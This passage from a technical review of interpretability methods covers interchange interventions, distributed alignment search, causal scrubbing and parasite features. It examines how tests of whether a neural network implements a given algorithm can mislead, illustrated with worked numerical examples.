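The order argument has an answer too. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it processes the examples one at a time. That removes the contradiction in principle, but it doesn't explain why LLaMA was even more sensitive to order than the sequential methods Shen's team tried.

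Shen and colleagues also distinguish two hypotheses that share a name. The first, from the regression studies, is that gradient descent trains a small model represented in the activations. The second is a bolder claim that Dai and colleagues made in 2023, that a prompt affects a language model much as fine-tuning the whole model would. Most of Shen's comparisons bear on the bolder claim. The team also fine-tuned a single matrix in one layer as a stand-in for the small model and again found a gap, but they couldn't search every part of the network where such a model might be.

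Deutch and colleagues reexamined the evidence for the bolder claim and found problems with the measurements. Dai's team had compared how examples in the prompt change each layer's attention output with how fine-tuning changes it. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. But they rescaled all the outputs to length 1 before subtracting. Let z be the original output, and let r and r′ be two unrelated random changes whose squared lengths are three times that of z. Then z + r and z + r′ are both twice as long as z, and after rescaling and subtracting, the measured changes point along r − z and r′ − z. Both contain −z, so their cosine is ¼ even though r and r′ are unrelated.

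Without the rescaling, the scores were low. The researchers also computed them for a model with random weights, which can't learn from examples. On four of five datasets, the similarity between prompting and fine-tuning was at least as high in the untrained model as in the trained one. On sentiment classification of film reviews, for example, the untrained model scored 0.18 and the trained model 0.17. Much of the apparent similarity therefore doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. A corrected measure based on attention patterns gave the hypothesis more support, with the trained model scoring higher on three of the five datasets.

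Fine-tuning also changes each layer using information from later layers. A forward pass can't easily reproduce this, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent that avoids this mismatch by training each layer separately to predict the next token. On average, it raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and that of attention patterns from 0.27 to 0.34. The scores were still low, and the team couldn't rule out that they rose for some other reason, such as larger changes to the weights.

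## Testing the algorithm's steps by intervening on the network

Comparing a network's outputs with an algorithm's can rule out the algorithm, but it can't show that the network follows its steps. To show that, researchers have to find the activations that supposedly hold the algorithm's intermediate values and check what those activations do.

### Reading a variable that the network doesn't use

An easy first check is to train a probe to read the variable from the activations, as Akyürek and colleagues did with their regression networks.

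Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the candidate algorithm first computes a + b. Even a probe that recovers a + b perfectly wouldn't show that the network adds in this order, because the probe may do the addition itself. If a layer stores a, b and c in three separate neurons, a linear probe can recover a + b by adding the first two, and it can recover b + c equally well.

The network may also contain a + b and not use it. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can hold a + b on every input without affecting any output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) therefore warn in *Causal Abstraction* that a successful probe doesn't guarantee that the activations play any causal role. A better probe wouldn't help, because probes only read activations, and finding out what the network does with them requires changing them.

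### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source, and a site, meaning the activations that supposedly hold the variable. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations at the site.
2. Run it on the base, overwrite the site with the recorded activations, and let the later layers finish.
3. Run the candidate algorithm on the base, with the variable set to its value on the source.
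4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

For the adding network, take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). Without any intervention, the outputs are 6 and 16. After the swap, the output depends on what the site holds:

| What the site holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final sum | 16 |
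| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

All five cases are compatible with a network that never makes a mistake, so ordinary testing couldn't distinguish them. The candidate algorithm predicts 12.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (number of pairs with τ(N(b, s)) = A(b, s)) / (number of pairs tested)

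N(b, s) is the network's output on base b when the site's activations come from source s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output on b when the variable's value comes from s. The function τ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms, for example by turning the higher of two scores into "true" or "false". If the source is always the same as the base, the swaps change nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

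IIA is a graded version of an exact relation, causal abstraction. Let i be an intervention on the network and x an input, and let τ now translate activations and interventions as well as outputs. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if

τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input and every intervention that has a translation. Mathematicians draw this as a square with two routes between opposite corners. On one route, a researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the result into the algorithm's variables. On the other, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the algorithm. The diagram "commutes" if both routes always arrive at the same values. In the example, overwriting the site with its activations for (4, 5, 7) translates into setting a + b to 9.

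The algorithm determines how the site's activations are translated. The site's activations on (4, 5, 7) count as "9", because a + b is 9 on that input. If the site had the same activations on another input where a + b is 10, they would have to count as both "9" and "10", and the algorithm could not be an abstraction of the network under this alignment. Activations that don't occur on any input have no translation.

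### Variables spread over many neurons

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested a small network on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The right answer is "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) both contain equal objects or both contain unequal objects. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm computes whether w = x, then whether y = z, and then whether those two answers agree.

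An interchange intervention can test this algorithm. For example, the right answer is "false" for both the base (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F). If the site holds the answer to "w = x", replacing its value in the base run with its value from the source run makes both pairs count as unequal, so the output should become "true". If the site held the network's final answer instead, the output would stay "false".

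The network had three layers and answered perfectly, even on objects it had never seen. The researchers first looked for groups of neighbouring neurons that could serve as the two variables. The best groups had an IIA of only 60%, where chance is 50%. But this search assumed that each variable has its own neurons, so the network might still run this algorithm.

A network with two neurons shows why that assumption can fail. Its inputs p and q are 0 or 1, and it computes whether both are 1:

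h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network gives the right answer for all four inputs. The neurons hold p and q rotated by 20°, so each neuron depends on both. Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ stands for p and copies its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). That should change p from 0 to 1 and make the output true. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, and their sum, 1.54, is too small to do so. If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20°, the two coordinates are exactly p and q. Copying the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum, 1.88, makes the output true.

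For larger networks, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes how researchers previously had to decide which alignments to test, and could miss real structure by testing the wrong ones. Even without rotations, there are 601 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32.

Geiger and Wu's team therefore used gradient descent to find the rotation, a method they call distributed alignment search, or DAS. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. For a rotation R, the new activations at the site are

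h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix and D picks out the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable. These coordinates come from the source and the rest come from the base. The network then finishes its run, and training adjusts R to make the output closer to what the algorithm gives after the matching swap. In practice, the researchers choose the layer and the number of coordinates, and DAS finds the directions. They restrict the map to rotations partly for efficiency, but flexibility is a danger here too, since a powerful enough nonlinear map may align a network with almost any algorithm.

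### What distributed alignment search found

The researchers tried three candidates for hierarchical equality, each of which solves the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA that DAS achieved for each:

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x, and whether y = z | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Only whether w = x | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Only the identity of w | 52% | 55% | 52% |

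The candidate that stores w and leaves all the comparisons to the last step clearly fails. The other two don't conflict, because the single-variable candidate is a less detailed version of the natural algorithm. The low scores in later layers suggest that the network has already combined the two comparisons by then.

Each score is the best of three attempts on the same data that DAS used to find the rotation, which tends to raise it. But the rival with the identity of w had the same advantages and still scored near chance, so fitting alone doesn't explain the 100%.

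Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the site held an equality relation. A site that stored both w and x would pass the same swap tests, because replacing the two objects also replaces the answer to "w = x". So they looked for a second rotation, within the directions DAS had found for "w = x", that would isolate the identity of w. Its IIA was at most 51%, so the network had apparently computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

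The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The candidate algorithm works out whether the first word implies the second, and reverses the answer if the sentences contain a negation. DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA in BERT's ninth layer. However, the directions for "the first word implies the second" could be split into directions for the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%, so the layer still represented the words themselves. The perfect score therefore didn't establish that the layer had worked out whether one word implied the other.

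*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, using a version called Boundless DAS that also learns how many directions each variable needs. The researchers asked Alpaca whether a price falls within a given range. They compared four candidate algorithms that always give the right answer, and concluded that Alpaca uses two yes/no variables, one for each end of the range.

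For example, suppose the range is $3 to $8, the base price is $5 and the source price is $9. If the site holds "the price is at least $3", the swap replaces a yes with a yes, so Alpaca should still accept $5. If the site holds the final verdict, Alpaca should reject it. With a source price of $2, both hypotheses predict a rejection, so that swap wouldn't distinguish between them.

### Causal scrubbing

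Many interchange interventions check that an output changes when it should. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a complementary test, which checks that a network keeps working when researchers replace everything the hypothesis implies they can safely replace.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs "true" if the first or second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C is irrelevant. If so, then when the network runs on (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4) without changing the output, because 8 is also greater than 3. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's from any input. Causal scrubbing picks such replacements at random and applies them all in one run. It also works backwards through the network,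 replacing the inputs that each component should ignore. For instance, A should depend only on the first number, so it receives its second and third numbers from another random input.

Redwood Research replaces irrelevant activations with those from random inputs because setting them to zero or to their average could give later layers values they never normally receive. A replacement from another input stays within the usual range and loses only the connection to the current input.

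The score is the share of performance the network keeps, where 100% is its original loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that recognises balanced brackets. The hypothesis was that some attention heads check the first bracket and the total counts, while another checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The scrubbed network kept 88% of its performance with a detailed account of how it makes the first check, 84% with a detailed account of the other, and 72% with both. The last run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

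The team had more trouble with induction heads, the mechanism that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The usual description recovered only 35% of a two-layer language model's performance on text where this kind of copying helps. They raised this to 86% by allowing the heads to match three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting more information through from the first layer, and treating three of the first layer's heads separately. The usual description had the basic idea right but left out a good deal.

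Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs count as equivalent. It doesn't intervene on the algorithm or compare its output with the network's after a swap. If two features always occur together in the data, they group the inputs in the same way, so the method can't tell which one the network uses.

Scrubbing can also hide the fact that a hypothesis is incomplete. Suppose one part of a network applies a rule of thumb and another part suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, the suppressing part only does harm. If a hypothesis leaves out the suppressing part, scrubbing it away improves the network's performance, which can make up for losses elsewhere.

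A few months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote of its scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author thought a score like 95% would have made an explanation look basically correct, but found it hard to say how useful a partly correct one is. Another researcher reported in the same discussion that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well under the method, so the low scores may have been due more to the explanations than to the test.

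### How a tester can make a hypothesis look good

The choice of inputs matters even in the adding example. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), the intervention would give 12 whether the site held a + b (9 + 3) or b + c (11 + 1). A thousand such pairs would give perfect IIA for a + b without ruling out b + c.

Unbalanced data have a similar effect. Suppose that w = x in only 10% of inputs in the equality task. Two random inputs then differ on whether w = x just 18% of the time, so the algorithm's output should stay the same in 82% of swaps. A site that the network ignores would therefore score 82%. Geiger and Wu's team balanced their data, which lowers that score to about 50%. Reporting IIA separately for the swaps that should change the output is also useful.

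A tester can also choose variables that are hard to get wrong. An algorithm with no intermediate variables, which only maps inputs to outputs, passes whenever the network is accurate. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness. A hypothesis that every detail matters allows no replacements, so the network keeps 100% of its performance. So the fall from 88% to 72% on the bracket task doesn't mean that the more detailed hypothesis was worse, because it exposed more claims to the test.

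The test is easier to pass when the site is large. If a tester swaps an entire layer, everything the later layers receive comes from the source, so the output is always the source's, and any variable that determines the final answer by itself would pass. In the equality network with 16 neurons per layer, the IIA for the natural algorithm rose from 88% with one direction per variable to 97% with two and 100% with eight. Trying many layers, sizes and random starts and reporting the best result raises the score further. Geiger and Wu's team also ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS failed on small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there were more random directions to choose from.

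There is no standard passing score. All three candidate algorithms that Geiger and Wu's team tested on BERT's ninth layer would have passed a 95% threshold, including one whose only variable is the identity of a single word, which scored 96%. A high score is stronger evidence for an algorithm if plausible rivals score much lower on the same swaps. Any score from a sample of swaps also has a margin of error.

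### States the network never reaches by itself

Every test of this kind assumes that the network processes the altered activations in its usual way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often produce combinations of activations that no input would produce.

It is hard to swap coordinates between natural states without producing an unnatural one. Suppose the network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The researchers proved that swapping coordinates will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes. They also measured the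 effect in practice for three common methods, including Boundless DAS. For each method, the altered states differed more from the natural ones than the natural states differed from one another.

Many of these differences are harmless. A change can't affect anything later if the next layer's weights cancel it. If the network uses only the sign of a value, an unusual size won't matter as long as the sign is right.

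But an unnatural state can also give the expected output for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues constructed a network that labels states as A or B. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network adds up three ReLU neurons and answers A if the total is positive. One of the three computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four natural states, so it never contributes to a normal answer. A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the average A and the average B, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer does become A. But the other two neurons are now at zero. The answer comes entirely from the neuron that is never active on natural inputs, so the successful intervention reveals nothing about how the network normally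 recognises an A.

An altered state may also look harmless in one context but change the output in another. Checking every context is impossible, so the researchers recommend reporting how far interventions move the activations and repeating the interventions in different contexts.

They also tried a partial remedy, adding a penalty to DAS when a swapped state is far from the average natural state with the same variable values. On the Alpaca task, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data, training with only a version of the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. The resulting rotations also transferred better to classes left out of training. Smaller deviations make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out.

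Some newer studies report these deviations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measures the displacement directly, because unchanged behaviour can't rule out hidden effects. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares altered and original activations in the language model Gemma 3. Their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and their lengths differed by no more than 10%, about as much as natural activations vary between inputs. Swapping activations at one position in the text recovered 24% of the model's stated confidence. A control swap at the next position recovered none, although it moved the activations by a similar amount, so general disruption can't easily explain the effect. Direction and length are still coarse measures, and a small step in an unusual direction could activate a neuron like the one in Grant's example.

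## When several algorithms pass the same test

Interchange interventions answer the simplest version of the post hoc objection, since a procedure that only matches a network's outputs will usually fail them. But a wrong algorithm might still pass. If two incompatible algorithms pass the same test on the same network, the test can't establish that the network runs either of them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data are compatible with only one value. An explanation is likewise identifiable if no other explanation passes the chosen tests.

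### Rival explanations of XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are two natural ways to compute it:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

If a and b are both 1, the first formula computes 1 and 1 on the way to its answer, and the second computes 0 and 0. They are different algorithms, yet a small network can pass every interchange intervention for both. Its first layer computes

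u = ReLU(a + b), v = ReLU(a + b − 1), t = ReLU(a)

and its second layer computes

r = ReLU(u + t − 3v − 1), s = ReLU(u − t − 2v)

The network outputs "true" if r + s is more than 0.5. In the first layer, u is positive when a or b is true, and v is positive only when both are. If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping v makes "a and b" false, so the first formula predicts "true". The network then has u = 2, v = 0 and t = 1, which gives r = 2 and s = 1, so it outputs "true". In the second layer, r represents "a and not b" and s represents "b and not a". Swapping r with the same base and source gives r = 1 and s = 0, so the output is again "true", as the second formula predicts. All the other swaps also match the predictions, so both formulas have an IIA of 100%.

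The network computes the first formula's variables and then the second's, so the formulas don't really conflict here. But a researcher who had found only one would have no reason to look for the other.

Méloux and colleagues looked for such rivals in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to try every circuit and search thoroughly for places where an algorithm might fit. They found more than one answer at each of four points:

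| What might be unique | What they counted | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly by themselves | 85 |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Ways to read its neurons as logic gates | 536 per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | Formulas with perfect IIA, out of two tried | 2 |
| The location | Perfect placements of those two formulas | 159 |

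For the second row, the researchers read each neuron as a logic gate by splitting its activations into low ones, which count as 0, and high ones, which count as 1. A neuron that computes a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It acts as "a or b" if the split comes after 0, and as "a and b" if the split comes after 1. The team accepted a reading only if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates before it. Even so, the 85 circuits had 45,543 readings in total.

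As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for researchers who start with a circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 for those who start with an algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

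These counts make the problem look worse than it is. The same algorithm in different neurons counts as two explanations, and circuits count separately even if the difference between them has no effect. Running a circuit by itself shows what it can do, but not whether the whole network relies on it. XOR also has only four inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. However, none of this explains away the finding that two different formulas both had perfect IIA, the test that was supposed to distinguish them.

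The researchers also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. This shows that circuits can be far from unique in a network trained on real images, but it isn't evidence for or against rival algorithms.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues used very simple alignment maps, which assign neurons to a variable and divide their activations into "0" and "1". Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

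1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
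5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the most surprising, but the researchers proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail for some language models in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

The adding network from the previous section shows how the proof works. The map gives every input its own code and writes that code into every coordinate. Suppose the base (1, 2, 3) has the code 17 and the source (4, 5, 7) has the code 52. Two of the coordinates are then (17, 17) on the base and (52, 52) on the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (52, 17), which no input produces. This pair identifies both the source and the base, so anyone who knows the candidate algorithm can work out what the output should be, which is 12 if the variable is a + b and 13 if it is b + c.

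The map now has to turn (52, 17) back into activations, and these can be any activations that don't occur on a real input. Activations that make the later layers output 12 support a + b, and activations that make them output 13 support b + c. Unused activations are always available, because there are uncountably many possible activations and only countably many swaps. The map in effect supplies the algorithm's answers, so the network only has to be able to produce each output.

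The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To see how often flexible maps succeed in practice, the researchers repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, in which a network checks whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. With rotations, IIA fell in the later layers, as it had in the original study. When they replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers for the algorithms that store whether w = x. IIA was more than 80% even for a network with random weights, which can't do the task.

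They also tested Pythia language models of four sizes on sentences about two people. A sentence might introduce Juana and Kristi and end with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned this task. The flexible map aligned the algorithm with all four models, although less accurately for the two that had not learned the task. For untrained models with random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size.

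The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task. That assumption matters when the source and the base are the same, because the swap then changes nothing and the network must produce the correct output on its own. In nearly all other swaps, the map can set the altered activations, so it can also correct the network's mistakes.

The one exception was the algorithm that stores only the identity of w, which stayed at about 50% even with the flexible map. A map trained on just 1,000 swaps scored above 99% on those same swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million didn't exceed 55% even on its training swaps. The map was apparently too small to memorise so many answers, so a low score under a flexible map may reflect the limits of the map rather than the algorithm.

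### Rocks and walls

Philosophers had a similar argument about physical objects decades earlier. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton that takes no input. A rock's physical state changes slightly from moment to moment. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second "B", the rock has gone through the program's states. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the word processor WordStar.

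David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these labels cover only what actually happened to the rock, whereas a computer running the program would also have done the right thing if it had started in another state. He noticed that requiring this of an object is still too weak. An object with a clock and a dial that records its starting state could meet the requirement for every automaton without inputs, because its state always identifies its whole history. So he also required a computation's state to have separate parts. Each part must correspond to a distinct part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the computation requires.

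Interchange interventions apply the first half of this answer, because they test what would happen if one part of the network had a different state. The 2025 theorem shows why the second half matters. In its proof, every coordinate records the entire input, like Chalmers's dial. The network gives the right output after every swap, but the coordinates are "parts" of the network only in the sense that some reversible function produces them.

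Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build on Chalmers's answer by proposing that a system implements an algorithm when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system. This makes the idea of matching causal structure precise but leaves open which maps between the system and the algorithm we should allow.

In a slightly simplified version of one of their examples, one algorithm for the equality task stores whether w = x and whether y = z, while another stores whether w = x and what the final answer will be. Either pair of stored values can be computed from the other, because y = z is true exactly when the second algorithm's two stored values agree. In this sense, the algorithms are the same computation with different variables. But changing only the stored value of "w = x" changes the first algorithm's answer and not the second's.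 To reproduce the first algorithm's behaviour in the second, one has to change both stored values at once. Whether these are two algorithms or one therefore depends on which changes we treat as a single intervention.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that false matches can occur even when the maps are linear, as rotations are. Such a match requires two directions in a layer's activations. One separates the inputs according to some feature, and the other changes the output when someone pushes the activations along it. A map that links the two makes it look as though the network uses the first direction to set the activations' position along the second, though it may never do so.

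The main example is carrying the one in two-digit addition. For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the tens digit goes up by one. If a researcher replaces this carry with "no carry" from another sum, such as 18 + 11, the model should answer 81 instead of 91.

Imagine a layer in which the network has already finished the carrying. The activation c is still 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without, but nothing later reads it. A second activation, d, is 0 for every normal input. If someone pushes d above 1, the answer goes up by ten, and below −1 it goes down by ten. Now take a map that reads the difference in c between source and base and adds it to both c and d:

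new c = c_base + (c_source − c_base)

new d = d_base + (c_source − c_base)

When only the base sum has a carry, the difference is −2, which moves d to −2 and changes the answer from 91 to 81. When only the source sum has a carry, d moves to 2 and the answer goes up by ten. If both sums have a carry, or neither does, nothing changes. The network passes every test for a carry variable at this layer, even though it ignores c.

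A rotation is less dangerous than a general linear map because it can't amplify the difference. It has to read and write along the same direction. The best direction here is the diagonal halfway between c and d, which moves d by 1, just short of what the swap needs. Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

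To find real cases, researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These maps rotate the activations, then apply a linear map to two of the coordinates. Llama 3.1 8B solves about 99% of two-digit sums, but earlier work with rotations had failed to locate the carry. With the new maps, the researchers seemed to find it in layer 20.

The researchers had several reasons to think this was a parasite. They moved the activations to many points on the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For comparison, they did the same with subject-verb agreement, where they expected a genuine variable. In that case, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

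Removing the two coordinates from the model lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. So Llama barely needs the supposed carry variable to add. This isn't conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing component.

In the most informative test, the team changed the algorithm and trained new maps in which the carry was supposed to change the answer by a number other than ten. The method worked for every number from one to nine, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Nobody thinks Llama adds seven when it carries a one, so the method's success with ten is weak evidence that Llama uses the carry at this layer.

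The team also tested two deliberately absurd cases. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama, they made a review's topic (entertainment or food) control whether the model called it positive or negative. On average, swapping the topic made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other label, for words that weren't used to train the map.

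These cases are related to the hidden routes that Grant and colleagues described, where an intervention activates a part of the network that is normally silent. A parasite can be harder to notice because the altered activations may resemble those of another ordinary input, so measuring how far an intervention moves the activations might not reveal it.

Sutter and colleagues recommend continuing to use flexible maps where simple ones fail, but checking each apparent success for parasites, though they don't offer a method that rules them out. They also point out that finding a parasite doesn't prove the real variable is absent. Llama may well represent the carry elsewhere, or in a form that a linear map can't isolate.

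### Choosing among the rivals

The most common reply to all this is to allow only simple maps. There is good evidence for it from networks whose algorithm is known in advance. Sutter and colleagues used a task with two equivalent formulas, where A, B and C are each true if a certain pair of objects is equal. They trained one network so that its second layer responded to swaps as the first formula requires, and another so that it followed the second formula. They then tested both formulas on both networks, with these approximate results for the second layer:

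| Formula the network was trained to follow | Map | IIA for (A and B) or (B and C) | IIA for B and (A or C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | Rotation | 100% | 75% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | Flexible | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| B and (A or C) | Rotation | 65% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | Flexible | 100% | 100% |

The rotation identified the right formula both times, while the flexible map didn't distinguish between the formulas. Requiring simple maps therefore rules out the theorem's answer-sheet maps and at least some wrong algorithms. It doesn't rule out the rivals that Méloux and colleagues found, whose maps were already about as simple as possible. It also doesn't rule out parasites, since adding a linear map on two coordinates was enough to create them.

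Allowing only simple maps can also rule out the algorithm a network actually uses. Other researchers have found recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, and a rotation may miss a variable stored that way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled rule for how flexible a map should be. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's success rose during training along with the model's performance, while an eight-layer flexible map succeeded from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear storage, but they say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

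Another option is to require that a map work on new inputs. This should rule out the answer-sheet map in the proof, which is an extreme case of memorisation. In one experiment, the researchers used different names for training and testing. The flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-weight Pythia model but worked perfectly on the trained one. This is the clearest sign that the map for the trained model depended on something the model had learned.

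The result depends heavily on how new the inputs are. In the earlier test on the same untrained model, the map passed on new sentences that used familiar names. The scores in the table above come from new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, and they didn't separate the two formulas under a flexible map. Parasites can also meet the requirement that a map work on new inputs, as the review experiment shows, because the two directions are real properties of the model and carry over to new words. The requirement can't help with XOR, which has only four possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about which maps to allow are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction, but the parasites show that a map can generalise well and still misdescribe the network.

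We could instead choose the shortest algorithm that passes. This would exclude explanations with needless steps, but Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. With "and", "or" and "not" as the basic operations, the first XOR formula needs four operations and the second needs five. If "and not" counts as a single operation, both need three. The ranking therefore depends on the language we use to write the algorithms, and the network doesn't determine which language to use.

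A preference for short explanations is more useful if it counts the length of the map as well as the algorithm. A map that stores the answer for every pair of inputs is enormous, so the explanation is long even if the algorithm is short. Counting the map would heavily penalize the maps in the theorem, but only slightly penalize the carry parasite, whose map adds just a few numbers to a rotation.

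A more relaxed reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, we can accept several explanations of a network if each lets us predict and control the network's behavior. Defenders of distributed alignment search have similarly argued that an explanation that predicts the effects of interventions is useful even if it relies on an unusual pathway through the network.

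Accepting several explanations is reasonable as long as people state which predictions they need. Someone who only wants to change Llama's answer by ten can use the parasite. But if Llama relied on this variable, removing it should have hurt the model's arithmetic, and it hardly did. Once the intended use is clear, we can reject the explanations that fail at it and use any of those that agree on every relevant prediction. However, a safety evaluator may not know in advance which predictions will matter, and two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about an input that nobody has tried.

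Finally, some competing algorithms may be versions of the same algorithm, an idea Sun and Toneva explore in their 2026 work on interpretive equivalence. Merging them removes disagreements that are only about detail, but the shared description predicts less, as with the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition. The two XOR formulas share only the fact that the answer is true when a and b differ. That description has no intermediate steps, so any accurate XOR network would fit it.

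Sometimes it is better to look for a more detailed algorithm than a more general one. In the XOR network at the start of this section, a description that includes u, v, t, r and s explains why both formulas pass, and loses nothing. Finding such a description may be hard in a large network. It also won't always show that every competing algorithm is correct. A full account of layer 20 in Llama would include a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and another that can shift the answer by ten. But if the parasite diagnosis is right, the account wouldn't include a step that leads from one to the other.

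## Controls and the amount of evidence needed

Asking for a carry that adds seven helped expose the false carry variable in Llama. Researchers can similarly check any interpretability method by running it on a system where they already know the right answer. The method should find a known mechanism if the system contains one, and find nothing if the system has no mechanism.

### A chip studied like a brain

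*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely. A simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, so missing data couldn't explain a poor result.

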